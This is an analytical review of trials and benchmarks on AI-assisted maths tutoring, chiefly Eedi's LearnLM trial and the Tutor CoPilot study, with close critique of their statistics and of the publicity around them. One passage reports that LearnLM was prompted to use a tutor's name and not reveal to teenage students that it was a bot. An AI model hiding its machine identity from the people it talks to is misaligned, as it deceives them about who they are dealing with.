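A tutor can know that 11 is wrong, or even that the ones column is wrong, without knowing that the child always takes the smaller digit from the larger. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested the two abilities separately in five small open models. The model that was best at detecting mistakes in a mixed set of right and wrong answers was the worst at choosing the student's misconception from a list of 55. The best model at choosing the misconception was right 54.5% of the time, far above the 2%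 or so expected from random guessing, but a tutor who relied on it would still start from the wrong misconception almost half the time.

They also found a problem with measuring detection on data like Bridge's, where every example was supposed to contain a mistake. A model can score higher on such data just by calling more answers wrong. The models did call more answers wrong when they could see the whole conversation, and on the mixed set, the share of correct answers they recognised as correct fell from 44% to 20%.

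A larger model can also do this poorly. *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used 922 real tutoring conversations in which a tutor had been fairly sure of the student's misconception. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given all 546 possible misconceptions and ranked the ten most likely, it put the right one first less often than simple keyword matching did. It did better when it first described the misconception in its own words, software found the listed misconceptions closest to that description, and the model then ranked those.

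A tutor glancing at some of the model's wrong diagnoses might well accept them. For example, one student thought that the gradient of a line is the point where it crosses the y-axis, but the model's diagnosis was that the student took the gradient to be the horizontal change. Both are confusions about gradient, but they need different explanations.

These results also show that Bridge's seven options are quick to scan but coarse, whereas a list of 546 is specific enough but too long to search while a child waits. A sensible compromise would be for a model to narrow the long list to three candidates for the tutor to choose from.

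Even a correct diagnosis only helps if the model uses it. Lee and colleagues gave their tutor models either the student's true misconception or a deliberately wrong one, and the choice barely changed how many students solved a follow-up problem. A language model, GPT-5-mini, played the students, and it may have recovered too easily whatever the tutor did. A wrong diagnosis might hinder real children more. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that giving a small model the correct diagnosis will improve its teaching.

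The leading models of late 2026 are much stronger than any of these and would probably do better, though they would still have to guess the error when a student writes only "11".

### Questions with the diagnosis built in

Eedi, the mathematics platform in the 2025 classroom trial, avoids much of this by diagnosing errors in advance. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes its library of more than 60,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question has one correct answer and three wrong ones, each of which corresponds to a common misconception.

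A question in this style about 15 − 6 might offer 9, 10, 11 and 21. A student who counts down six numbers but starts by saying "15" ends on 10. A student who takes the smaller digit from the larger gets 11, and one who adds gets 21. When a student picks 11, the platform can look up the explanation for that option and pass it to the model, as it did in the trial. The prompt included an instruction to address the student's misconception "if they have one".

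So people still diagnose the error, but they are question writers who had time to think about it, and every student who picks that option benefits from their work. The Google and Eedi team attributes the model's strong performance partly to these ready-made questions and explanations. They doubt that we can learn much from the trial about subjects like history or literature, where answers are open to interpretation and wrong ones don't form a tidy set.

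The method depends on students choosing an option because they believe it. Suppose 20 of 100 students guess at random and 30 others hold one of the misconceptions. About 15 of the guessers will pick a wrong option, so a third of the 45 wrong answers will come with a diagnosis that doesn't apply. The other five guessers will be right by luck. In the trial, only a wrong first answer triggered help automatically, so a lucky guess could hide a student who needed it. A student who makes a careless slip will also get help with a misconception they don't have.

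Open answers are a bigger gap. A student who types a number or writes out their working hasn't picked an option that can be looked up, so the tutor or the model has to diagnose the error. Models that read images are particularly weak here. *The Aftermath of DrawEduMath* (2026) tested four of them on students' handwritten work. When the models wrongly described work that contained an error, 29% to 35% of their wrong descriptions matched what a correct solution would show, and so left out the error the tutor needed to see.

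Even a deliberate choice can have more than one cause. In one of Mitton and colleagues' examples, a student chose 14 as the value of 7². The tutor labelled the error as confusing squaring with doubling, while the model labelled it as multiplying the base by the exponent. Both errors give the same answer for any square. The tutor in that conversation went straight to "7 x 7" without asking how the student got 14. Asking for 7³ would have helped, because a student who multiplies by the exponent would answer 21.

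## Editing a drafted reply before the student sees it

The 2025 classroom trial, the clearest test so far of the edit scheme, used Eedi's ready-made diagnoses. Google provided the model, LearnLM, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash with extra training for teaching. Eedi provided the platform and the tutors. The trial ran for seven weeks in May and June, with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five UK secondary schools. Their classes used Eedi for about an hour a week.

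All 17 tutors were qualified teachers. Ten had taught for more than ten years, and only two for less than six. They were therefore a much harder comparison for LearnLM than the novices in Wang and colleagues' data, who used stock phrases.

### From a wrong answer to a sent message

Students worked through short units of multiple-choice questions, each unit on one topic. A supervised session went as follows:

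1. A student got the first question of a unit wrong. The platform alerted the tutors on call, and one of them opened a chat.
2. The platform assembled a prompt for LearnLM from the question, the student's answer, Eedi's ready-made diagnosis and an explanation of the correct answer.
3. LearnLM drafted a message.
4. The tutor approved, edited or replaced the draft, with instructions to revise it until they would be happy to send it as their own.
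5. The platform sent the message. The student replied, and LearnLM drafted the next one. A typical session had about eight turns.
6. After the chat, the student tried the same question again.

The prompt also varied with the student's predicted quiz score. If the platform predicted 80% or more, the prompt included an instruction to help with more advanced concepts. If it predicted less than 50%, the prompt included an instruction to use brief, simple language. For every student, LearnLM had to write one short line at a time, ask only one question per message and never give the answer.

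The prompt also gave LearnLM a tutor's name and told it not to reveal to students that it was a bot. Students had learned when they agreed to take part that their tutors might use AI, but the chat looked the same whether or not a model was drafting. This helped the experiment by making it hard for students' feelings about AI to affect their behavior in only one kind of session.

### Two levels of randomisation

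The researchers first randomly assigned each student to one of two groups for the whole trial. After a mistake, the 91 students in the first group got a static hint, a pre-written message about the misconception behind their chosen option. The 74 students in the second group chatted with a tutor.

Each time a student in the tutoring group started a session, the platform randomised again, this time deciding whether the tutor would write every message alone or supervise LearnLM. The same student could get an unaided tutor on one question and LearnLM's drafts on the next.

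This second step made a small trial more informative. The analysis covers 504 sessions with a tutor alone and 467 with supervised LearnLM, or about 13 sessions per student. Each student could have both kinds of session, so the comparison doesn't depend on whether one group had stronger students. The same tutors worked in both conditions, so neither condition had better tutors.

Students could cancel a chat and get a hint from the platform instead. If they cancelled before the first message arrived, the researchers counted the session as a hint. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* argues that this barely affects the comparison between the two kinds of tutoring, since students didn't yet know which they had. But students did know how long they had been waiting, so if drafts made the first message arrive sooner or later, impatient students would have dropped out of one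 condition more than the other. The session counts, 504 and 467, show little sign of this, since chance alone could easily produce that split.

### How much the tutors changed

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors sent 2,691 of them (74.4%) without any change. They edited or replaced the other 926.

The researchers measured each edit by its Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The distance from "Okay" to "Great" is 4. Tutors changed about 73 more drafts by only one or two characters, usually to remove an emoji. Adding these to the unchanged drafts gives the trial's headline figure of 76.4% approved with minimal or no edits.

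The median edit changed 59 characters, or about ten words of English, in messages that were one line long. The Google and Eedi team describes this as just a few words, which understates the change. Half of the edits were at least that large, so the tutors substantially rewrote about one draft in eight.

Eedi's November 2025 announcement of the results reported that tutors approved 82.3% of the drafts with no edits or edits of one or two characters, which would be over 200 more drafts than 76.4%. Neither document explains the difference. The 76.4% is the better figure to use because it follows from the counts in the full paper and Eedi's later accounts match those counts.

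A busy tutor may approve a draft that is only acceptable, so approval doesn't show that it is good. Edit distance is also a poor guide to an edit's importance, since one of the one-character edits corrected a wrong number.

### Why they changed it

The researchers sorted the edits by their main apparent purpose. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested a reason for every edit, two researchers condensed these into a shorter list, and two expert tutors checked the label on each edit. Nobody asked the tutors for their reasons as they edited, so the labels are judgments made afterwards from the text.

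| Reason | Share of edits | LearnLM's draft | What the tutor sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing | 44.3% | Told a student who had the right answer to explain in their own words why it was right | Confirmed the answer and gave the explanation: after subtracting 3, multiply all of p − 3 by 4 |
| Clarity | 33.6% | Asked what subtracting 0 from 20 means "in this context" | Asked how many students are in the class |
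| Tone | 19.5% | Began "Okay 6 is a factor of 6" | Began "Great 6 is a factor of 6" |

Tutors who edited drafts for pacing mostly did so to let a student move on. All five tutors interviewed after the trial raised the problem of drafts that held students back from moving on. One described LearnLM drafts that dug into why an answer was right when the student just wanted to leave. Another reported overriding the draft because students became frustrated and lost all interest in the question. Craig Barton, Eedi's head of education, says in Eedi's *AI in Education #7* that the larger edits tended to come at the end of conversations for this reason.

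LearnLM often kept questioning students after they had answered correctly, probably in part because of its prompt. When a student gave the correct answer, the prompt allowed LearnLM either to send them back to the lesson or to "dig deeper" in case they were guessing. Guessing is a sensible worry with multiple-choice questions, since a typed "B" doesn't show whether the student understood. A stricter rule about when to stop might have saved the tutors many edits while letting more lucky guesses through.

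The prompt also asked for "a creative variety of emojis", which tutors then spent time deleting. One tutor thought the emojis seemed fake and that students noticed. So tutors in this trial spent part of their editing correcting for the prompt's instructions. A platform could reduce this work by studying the edits and changing the prompt.

Other edits added information that wasn't in the model's prompt. The prompt didn't include a student's earlier chats, so LearnLM couldn't greet a student as someone the tutor had already helped twice that day. A tutor could add that greeting, and one said that this kind of rapport mattered to them.

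The clarity example shows a more basic use of editing, putting a question in words a 13-year-old can use. Asking what a subtraction means "in this context" is accurate but hard to answer. "How many students are in the class?" expresses the same idea more simply. A newer model might write the clearer question on its own, since LearnLM's base model is now well behind Google's best.

### Results for students

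The researchers measured whether the student corrected the original mistake on the second try, whether they got any later question in the unit right, and whether they got the first question of the next unit right. They called the second outcome resolving the misconception. These are the success rates, adjusted for each student's performance in the ten weeks before the trial.

| Outcome | Static hint | Tutor alone | Supervised LearnLM | Random guessing |
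|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question corrected | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% | 33.3% |
| Misconception resolved | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% | 66.7% |
| Next topic's first question correct | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% | 25.0% |

Both kinds of tutoring did far better than hints at getting students to correct the original question. This is a fairly easy test, though, because the student has just spent several minutes discussing that question, and a tutor who gave too much away would still get a right answer. Both kinds of tutoring were also above 90%, which left little room for one to beat the other.

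"Misconception resolved" is a generous name for the second outcome. A student who missed the retry got two attempts at a new question on the same topic, and any correct answer counted. Someone guessing at random, but never repeating a wrong option on the same question, has a 1/3 chance on the retry and then a 1/2 chance of getting the new question within two attempts:

$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3}$$

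Two-thirds of students who only guessed would count as having resolved their misconception. The 95% rates are well above that, but they don't mean that 95% of students had lost the misconception.

Performance on the next unit's first question is the most informative outcome, because students answer it without help and the tutor hasn't discussed it. The units build on one another, so understanding one should help with the next. Students who got one unit's first question right, and so needed no help, answered the next unit's first question correctly 69.0% of the time. Students who had a session with supervised LearnLM came within about three percentage points of that.

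### The 5.5-point advantage

Supervised LearnLM beat the tutor alone by 5.5 percentage points on the next topic. Google's *Our latest commitments in AI and learning* and Barton's summary for teachers, Eedi's *AI empowers the teacher so they can help more children*, both gave this number as a main finding without an interval. The 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points, so the data are compatible with a large advantage, no advantage or a slight disadvantage.

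The team used Bayesian statistics, which assign a probability to each possible size of the effect. Given their statistical model, there is a 93.6% chance that supervised LearnLM was better than the tutor alone. By a rough calculation from the interval, there is about an 84% chance that the advantage exceeded 2 points and about a 10% chance that it exceeded 10.

Whether the two conditions differ significantly depends on the interval for the difference between them, which includes zero here. One reader of Eedi's newsletter argued that the difference was not significant because the conditions' separate intervals overlap (55.8% to 65.4% for the tutor alone, 61.1% to 71.2% for LearnLM). As a reply pointed out, overlap alone doesn't show this. Two intervals can overlap somewhat even when the conditions clearly differ.

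The 5.5 points amount to about 18 extra correct answers over seven weeks, out of 328 next-topic answers after LearnLM sessions.

Barton wrote that Eedi had hoped the AI would do almost as well as the human tutors and hadn't expected it to do better. On the other two outcomes, LearnLM's advantage was only 1.8 and 0.4 points. An unpredicted difference that is also the largest of three will often shrink when the study is repeated.

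The next-topic comparison includes only students who reached the next unit on the same day. It can show whether help carried over for a few minutes or hours, but students may forget an explanation by the following week. Short studies can also miss effects that appear later. Barton reports that an earlier trial of Eedi in 20 schools found no clear effect at six months but did find one at twelve.

The same-day rule also removed a slightly larger share of the LearnLM sessions, since a same-day answer followed 70% of them and 75% of the sessions with a tutor alone. Some of the missing cases are harmless, because the last unit in a sequence has no next unit. But if LearnLM sessions took longer, as they did in a small simulation after the trial, slower students may have run out of lesson time more often after them. That would leave slightly stronger students in the LearnLM group.

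This probably doesn't matter much. Matching the 75% rate would have added about 20 answers after LearnLM sessions. If all of them had been wrong, LearnLM's unadjusted success rate would have fallen from 66.8% to 62.9%, close to the 61.7% for tutors alone. If half had been right, it would have fallen only to 65.8%. The difference between 75% and 70% could also be due to chance.

One student's answers tend to resemble each other, so 13 answers from one student contain less information than 13 answers from different students. The trial's outcome models adjust for each student's earlier performance, but the paper doesn't describe any term for the tutor or for repeated sessions by the same student.

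This matters more for the comparison with hints, where each student stayed in one group. A standard formula gives the factor by which repeated answers inflate the variance of an average:

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers per student and $\rho$ is the correlation between two answers from the same student. With 13 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.6, which makes the true interval about a quarter wider than one that ignores the repetition. A 26-point advantage over hints on the original question would still be clearly above zero with the wider interval. The tutor-alone advantage over hints on the next topic is only 4.6 points, and its interval includes zero even before widening (−0.7 to 9.7).

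The 5.5-point comparison is safer because the platform randomised each session separately. A strong student tends to raise the success rate of both kinds of tutoring, so the similarity among that student's answers largely cancels out. The interval does not measure how far the result would apply to other students. If LearnLM's drafts suited some teenagers much better than others, 74 teenagers from five schools would be a small sample to generalise from.

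The same tutors worked both with LearnLM's drafts and alone, which makes the comparison fairer but also lets the conditions influence each other. Some tutors said they had learned from the drafts. If they used LearnLM's kind of question when working alone, the tutor-alone sessions improved and the trial underestimated the advantage of the drafts.

The influence could also have gone the other way. Tutors knew when they had drafts, and one came to feel disappointed when a session had none. A tutor who preferred supervising might put less effort into writing replies alone. Tutors also switched between the two kinds of work within a lesson, so a demanding session of one kind could draw attention away from the other. We can't tell from the trial which effect was larger.

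### Did the editing help?

Bibi Groot of Eedi, who co-led the trial, has a working hypothesis about why supervised LearnLM may have done better. LearnLM was prompted to get students to find their own mistakes, so it asked them to think about their reasoning, while the experienced teachers tended to spot the misconception and fix it as fast as they could. A student who works out what went wrong may be better prepared for the next topic than one who is just given a clear correction.

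If this is right, some of the pacing edits may have done harm. In the example above, the tutor deleted a request that the student explain the answer and supplied the explanation instead. Groot thinks this habit held the human tutors back. But a question only helps a student who is willing to answer it, and tutors reported that some students had stopped being willing. Cutting the conversation short may have kept those students working.

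No student in the trial received LearnLM's drafts unedited, so the trial can't separate the value of the draft from the value of the edit. A comment on No More Marking's *Maybe LLM tutors might be able to work* adds that an expert reviewed the model's messages before they were sent, while the human tutors' own messages got no such review. The trial compares a tutor who has a drafting model with a tutor who doesn't, and it doesn't show that LearnLM is a better tutor than a teacher.

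A trial could separate them by randomising drafts that a tutor wanted to change. Half would go out as edited and half as LearnLM wrote them, except where the tutor had found an error or something unsafe. Tutors made over 900 edits in seven weeks, so even a trial of this size would have had plenty of cases. However, tutors might reasonably object to sending messages they had wanted to change.

### Who ran the trial

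Google and Eedi staff designed the trial, analysed it and wrote the paper. Google makes the model, and Eedi sells the platform. Their involvement doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the paper gives readers many details for checking them, including the full prompt, unadjusted success rates, the intervals and every factual error the audit found. But the developers, rather than an independent team, made choices that could affect the results, such as which outcomes to use and how to treat cancelled sessions.

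The publicity was less careful than the paper. In the November announcement, Eedi's chief executive, Ben Caulfield, called the research "the first definitive proof" that AI can safely deliver tutoring of this quality at scale. The announcement also claimed that the AI had doubled the human tutor's impact on the next topic, from 4.5 points above a hint to 10. That ratio is very unstable because the tutor's own advantage over a hint could be close to zero or close to 10 points. Barton later wrote that the trial was a small first study and not definitive proof.

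Daisy Christodoulou of No More Marking, who is not affiliated with either company, called it the best study of its kind so far, but said there wasn't much difference between the human tutor and the supervised model. That is a fair reading of all three outcomes together.

### The larger second trial

Eedi and Google DeepMind began a second trial in April 2026. Eedi's *Launched* gives its size as 1,525 students in Years 8 to 10 at 10 UK schools, over 12 weeks. The registry entry, Brazão's *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), planned for about 1,200 students in four groups:

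| Group | Planned students | Help after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Static content | 225 | Eedi's usual explanations and practice |
| AI tutor, session information | 375 | Model knows the question, the answer and the misconception |
| AI tutor, student history | 375 | Model also knows past performance, earlier misconceptions and place in the curriculum |
| Tutor alone | 225 | An expert tutor without a model |

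Eedi states that, in both groups that use the AI tutor, a human tutor reviews, edits or rejects every message before it reaches the student. The second trial therefore uses the edit scheme, like the first, and also has no group that receives drafts without human review.

It does fix several problems with the first trial. Each student stays in one group throughout, so any benefit can build up over the term. The main outcome is the student's score on STAR Maths, a standardised test made by another company, which students take at the start and end. That gives one final result per student, so repeated sessions no longer complicate the main comparison. Barton also says an independent team will run the analysis.

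Each tutor still works in every condition, switching from day to day. A tutor who picks up a good question from a draft on Monday can ask it on Tuesday when working without drafts, so the trial may again understate what the drafts add.

The trial is also better designed to compare the two AI groups with each other than either one with the tutor alone. Brazão calculates a 58.6% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between the AI groups, and a 99.2% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. The tutor-alone group is smaller, so a small advantage over it would be harder to detect unless the analysis combines the two AI groups.

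The student-history group tests one thing that tutors added by hand in 2025, their knowledge of the student. The history can replace only part of that knowledge. Eedi gives the model a record of what a student has learned and struggled with but withholds their name, age, gender and ethnicity, partly because another study found that a model gave Black students more praise and softer feedback. The tutor would still have to add a personal greeting.

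Eedi promised results for summer 2026, and Barton later expected them by September. As of early December, neither company appears to have published any. Groot predicted that the tutor alone and the AI tutor without student history would perform about equally well, and that the history group would do better than both. The AI tutor without history most closely resembles the one in the first trial, so Groot apparently didn't expect the 5.5-point advantage to produce a clear lead on a standardised test.

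Eedi's next large trial will add little to the evidence on editing. *Bridging the Gap* (Goel, 2026), the trial's registry entry, describes a study of about 15,000 pupils in the 2026–27 school year that compares Eedi's AI dialogue with ordinary teaching. It mentions live human tutors for students who ask for help, but not tutors who review the model's messages.

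## Choosing among several suggested replies

LearnLM drafted every message in its sessions. Tutor CoPilot, which Wang and colleagues built into the platform of the company FEV Tutor, drafts replies only when the tutor asks for help, and it offers three instead of one. The tutors who tested it in 2024 were also much less experienced than those in the LearnLM trial.

### From the button to the message

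The button is on the tutor's screen, alongside the problem, a shared whiteboard and the chat. Wang (2024) illustrated its use with an invented exchange. Bob has 10 apples and gives 5 to Alice, and the tutor asks how many he has left. The student types "3?" and the tutor can now do the following:

1. The tutor presses the button.
2. The software collects the lesson topic and the ten most recent chat messages, and removes names.
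3. GPT-4 writes three replies, each following a different strategy, with prompts based on the Bridge method.
4. The tutor picks a reply and can edit it or ask for a new version. The tutor can also open a menu of seven more strategies, and choosing one puts a new suggestion in the box.
5. The tutor sends the result, or ignores all of it and types something else.

The menu offers a solution method, a worked example, a minor correction, a similar problem, a simpler question, confirmation of a correct answer, and encouragement. The three strategies that appear first are presumably the rest of Bridge's ten named strategies: explaining a concept, asking a question, and giving a hint. If so, a tutor has to click again to get "encourage the student", which novices already overuse.

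In *What Happens When an AI Assistant Helps the Tutor* (Langreo, 2024), Susanna Loeb, one of the researchers, explained why the team used strategies. They had first asked ChatGPT how an expert would respond to a student who thought that 10 − 7 was 5. ChatGPT just gave the correct answer, 3. Telling it which strategy to use worked much better.

The tutor never has to name the error, and the prompt doesn't seem to include an error category either, so a tutor can pick the hint because it reads well, without wondering why the student typed "3?". Seeing three different replies might lead the tutor to think a little about the cause, since asking how the student got 3 makes sense only if the tutor doesn't already know.

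In an early pilot with a small group of tutors, suggestions took more than 30 seconds to appear, which is a long time for a child to wait. The researchers traced the delay to the way the software retrieved data and fixed it before the trial.

### The trial and its two sets of numbers

The trial ran from 27 March to 17 May 2024 in nine schools in one southern US district. The students were in grades 3 to 6, roughly ages 8 to 12, and had performed below grade level on the state test the previous spring. The platform matched each student with whichever tutor was available at login, so Wang and colleagues randomised the tutors instead of the students. A student could have a tutor with the tool in one session and a tutor without it in the next.

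Wang and colleagues gave higher numbers in their 2024 version than in the November 2025 one, so news coverage and later papers often describe a larger trial.

| | 2024 version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Tutors | 900, everyone assigned to a group | 783, those who taught at least one session in the study |
| Students | 1,800, everyone the district identified | 1,013, those who attended at least one of these sessions |
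| Sessions analysed | 4,136 | 4,136 |

Both versions base their main results on the same sessions, so the trial lost no evidence. The later numbers are better because they count only the people who contributed data. Of the 783 tutors, 388 had the tool and 395 did not.

### Four points across all sessions

FEV's lessons end with an exit ticket, a short test that a student must pass without the tutor's help to move on to the next lesson. Students whose tutors had the tool passed it in about 66% of sessions, compared with 62% for the other students.

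This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it includes every session with a tutor who had the tool, whether or not the tutor pressed the button. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| Outcome | Tutor alone | Effect of having the tool | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student attempted the exit ticket | 84.3% | +1.9 points | −0.3 to 4.1 |
| Student passed, if they attempted it | 73.2% | +3.1 points | 0.4 to 5.8 |
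| Student passed, counting all sessions | 61.7% | +4.0 points | 1.1 to 6.9 |

By these estimates, about a third of the gain came from more students reaching the exit ticket, and the rest from more of them passing it. The tool added about 80 passes over 2,014 sessions, or one for every 25 sessions. That is a modest gain, but the tool is cheap and the tutors used it in only a minority of their sessions.

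### Fourteen points where tutors used it

Wang and colleagues also estimated that using the tool in a session raised the chance of passing by 14 points. They couldn't get this by comparing sessions with and without the tool, because tutors may press the button more often when a student is struggling. They started from the randomised comparison and scaled it up. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

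$$\text{effect of use} = \frac{\text{effect of having the tool}}{\text{share of sessions with use}}$$

Dividing 4 by 14 gives 0.29, which implies that tutors used the tool in under a third of their sessions. The platform's records show a similar rate, with tutors pressing the button in 599 of the 2,014 sessions, or 30%. Tutors received no reminders to use the tool, and 149 of the 388 never did.

The calculation assumes that having the tool made no difference in the other 70% of sessions, which may not be quite true. Before the trial, tutors in the tool group studied real student mistakes alongside replies generated by Tutor CoPilot and practised with a partner. They may have remembered some of those replies, or picked up ideas from earlier suggestions. Wang and colleagues expect the training to have had little effect, since all the tutors had already learned similar practices. But if it added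 one point across all sessions, the effect of using the tool would fall from 14 points to about 10.

The 14-point estimate is also imprecise, with an interval from about 4 to 24. Wang and colleagues describe it as a rise from 62% to 76%, but 62% is the pass rate for all sessions without the tool. If tutors used the tool when students were struggling, those students would have had a lower pass rate without it and might not have reached 76% with it.

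The paper is less clear about how heavily tutors used the tool within a session. It gives a total of just over 2,000 uses, but also an average of about ten per session in the 599 sessions where tutors used it, which would make about 6,000. The session count is safer to rely on because it fits the ratio of 4 to 14.

Tutors used the tool for more than responding to wrong answers. According to an automatic classifier, 48% of uses came while the student was still working on a problem, and 40% came after an attempt, when the tutor was giving feedback.

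### Which tutors benefited

FEV rates its tutors by observing a sample of their sessions. Wang and colleagues split the tutors into thirds by this rating and by time at the company.

| Tutors | Exit tickets passed without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated third | 56% | 65% |
| Least experienced third | 61% | 68% |

When the lowest-rated tutors used the tool, their students did at least as well as students of the highest-rated tutors without it. For tutors in the top third on both measures, the estimated gain was only 0.2 points, though with a wide margin of error.

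The trial gives fairly good evidence that the tool helped lower-rated tutors, but the evidence that they gained more than higher-rated tutors is weaker than it appears from the 9-point figure. In the supplement, the gap between the gains of the lowest-rated and highest-rated tutors is 5.9 points, with an interval from about −1 to 13, so it is unclear how much less the tool helped the others. A larger gain for weaker tutors is plausible, since a suggestion helps more if the tutor would otherwise have sent something worse.

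More experienced tutors were also slightly less likely to use the tool, although the difference could be due to chance. Tutors who already know what to say have little reason to ask for three suggestions.

### How the tutors' messages changed

Wang and colleagues used message classifiers to test whether the two groups of tutors taught differently. They had trained the classifiers on 3,000 examples that GPT-4 labelled and two of the researchers corrected.

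Tutors with the tool had about 10% higher odds of asking a student to explain their reasoning in any given message, and about 10% lower odds of sending generic praise. Both changes are improvements, but the first is small in absolute terms. Tutors sent about 57 classified messages per session, and only 3% of messages asked for an explanation, so a 10% increase means roughly one extra request every six sessions. The SCALE Initiative, an education research group at Stanford, describes this in its *Research Notes* as an increase of 10 percentage points, but the actual increase is about 0.3 percentage points.

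One of the early claims has also weakened. In the 2024 version, Wang and colleagues reported that tutors with the tool were less likely to give away the answer, and Loeb repeated this to Langreo. In the 2025 analysis, which accounts for similarities among messages between the same student and tutor, the odds of giving away the answer were only 5% lower with the tool, a difference that could easily be chance.

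The changes also varied with the tutors' ratings.

| Tutors | Asking for an explanation | Guiding questions | Generic praise | Giving away the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest-rated third | 21% higher odds | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Middle third | No clear change | 13% higher odds | 23% lower odds | No clear change |
| Highest-rated third | No clear change | 16% higher odds | No clear change | 11% lower odds |

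These changes are hard to match to the students' results. The highest-rated tutors asked more guiding questions and gave away fewer answers, yet their students gained less than those of the lowest-rated tutors. The least experienced tutors used less generic praise but didn't clearly increase any of the good teaching moves, and their students' pass rate still rose by 7 percentage points.

A possible explanation is that the classifiers missed the strategies that helped most. The researchers dropped "explain a concept" and "give a hint" from this analysis because the classifiers couldn't identify them reliably. Those are probably two of the three strategies that appeared first on the tutor's screen. In interviews, tutors also praised the clear definitions and hints, and found the tool useful for topics such as the difference between the mean and the median.

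### Suggestions that were "too smart"

Eighteen tutors discussed the tool with the researchers a week after the trial. They generally found it helpful, but a common complaint was that its suggestions were "too smart" for the student's grade, so tutors had to simplify them before sending.

This is predictable from the information GPT-4 received. Wang and colleagues list the conversation, the lesson topic and the strategy as inputs, but not the student's grade or reading level, so the model had to infer these from the rest. LearnLM's prompt, by contrast, included an instruction to use simpler language when the platform predicted that a student would struggle. Adding the grade to the prompt would be easy, and current models would probably follow it well.

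Tutors may have had other complaints that they kept to themselves. They gave their views in a group discussion led by one of the researchers, with FEV managers taking part. The researchers told the tutors that nobody was evaluating them, but it is still awkward to criticise a new tool in front of the people who built it.

### End-of-year tests

Wang and colleagues registered students' end-of-year score on MAP, a standardised mathematics test, as the trial's first outcome. They found no effect on it. Having all sessions, rather than none, with a tutor who had the tool changed the score by an estimated −0.004 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.10 to 0.09.

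The trial had almost no chance of finding one. In the previous school year, each extra exit ticket that a student passed went with a MAP score about 0.02 standard deviations higher. Students in the trial attended about four sessions each. If the tool adds 0.04 passes per session, the expected gain for a student who always had a tutor with the tool is:

$$4 \times 0.04 \times 0.02 \approx 0.003 \text{ standard deviations}$$

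The interval extends about thirty times that far in either direction. For a full year of 30 sessions, the same method gives 0.024 standard deviations, and Wang and colleagues calculate that a trial would need about 16,000 students to confirm it.

Even 0.024 is probably too high, because it rests on the assumption that passing an exit ticket causes the higher score. A student who works hard will pass more exit tickets and also learn more in ordinary lessons, so some of the link is not due to tutoring.

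Changing the main outcome after registering a trial is usually suspicious, because it lets researchers choose whichever result looks best. Here the reason is believable, because students changed tutors more often than planned, so few had enough sessions with the tool to affect their scores on a yearly test. The exit-ticket result also holds after a correction for testing several session outcomes. But it comes from the company's own short tests, taken minutes after the tutoring, and the trial gives no evidence that students remembered more in June.

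### Student surveys

Students also rated their sessions and tutors, and said whether they felt able to learn difficult mathematics. The researchers had expected the tool to improve these answers, but found no effect on any of them.

Student ratings had little room to improve. Without the tool, tutors already averaged 4.74 out of 5 and sessions 4.77. Students also answered the survey after fewer than half of the sessions. Children who meet a new tutor almost every time may not notice when one asks slightly better questions.

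The lack of a drop in ratings is still useful to know, because students can get annoyed when a tutor keeps asking them to explain themselves, as some of the LearnLM tutors reported. There was no sign of that here, though tutors with Tutor CoPilot asked for only a few more explanations.

### How certain is the gain?

Wang and colleagues randomised tutors, but in their main analysis they calculated standard errors as if each student-tutor pair were independent. A good tutor's students will all tend to do better, so this makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

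The usual solution is to group the sessions by tutor. The supplement includes a similar model, which gives each tutor and each student their own starting level.

| Model | Gain in exit tickets passed | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis | 4.0 points | 1.5 | 1.1 to 6.9 |
| Separate levels for tutors and students | 3.7 points | 1.6 | 0.6 to 6.8 |

The gain still holds, but the evidence for it is weaker. The chance of a result this large if the tool did nothing rises from under 1% to about 2%. The increase in requests for explanations and the fall in generic praise also hold, but the overall increase in guiding questions does not. The breakdown by tutor rating has no such check, so the 9-point figure deserves more caution than the 4-point one.

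One of the researchers, Rose Wang, also worked part-time for FEV to build the tool. The paper discloses this, and the team registered its analysis plan before seeing the data. An independent trial would still be valuable, as it would for LearnLM.

### Choosing or editing?

The trial doesn't show which part of the combined scheme produced the gain. A tutor might have sent the first suggestion unchanged, spent a minute rewriting it, or read all three and typed something new. Each "use" in the records is either a first press of the button or a choice from the menu, and the researchers couldn't tell which. They noticed large differences in how tutors adapted the suggestions but didn't measure them.

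It may be possible to learn from the existing data how often tutors changed the suggested text, and whether they did so more for younger students. The software stored each suggestion and its strategy, and the platform kept the chat. Someone with access could compare the suggestions with the next message the tutor sent, much as the LearnLM team measured its tutors' edits.

The trial can't show whether having a choice helped, because no group of tutors received a single suggestion, or suggestions that they couldn't edit. The 4 points are the combined effect of everything in the trial, including the training. A platform could test the choice quite cheaply by showing some tutors three suggestions and others only one, chosen at random from the same three. If students did equally well in both groups, the extra suggestions would only add to the tutor's reading.

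### After the trial

FEV added Tutor CoPilot to all its sessions after the trial, according to *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL. But the company was no longer active by January 2025, so the wider rollout lasted only months. The researchers have published the Bridge prompts and a tutorial on the tool, which other platforms could use to build their own.

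J-PAL lists Eedi among the companies that have adapted the idea. The trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* is the closest later test, but it is not a replication of the Tutor CoPilot trial, because the scheme, the tutors' experience and the students' ages all differed. SCALE Initiative compares the two designs but wrongly says that students in the Tutor CoPilot trial were randomly assigned.

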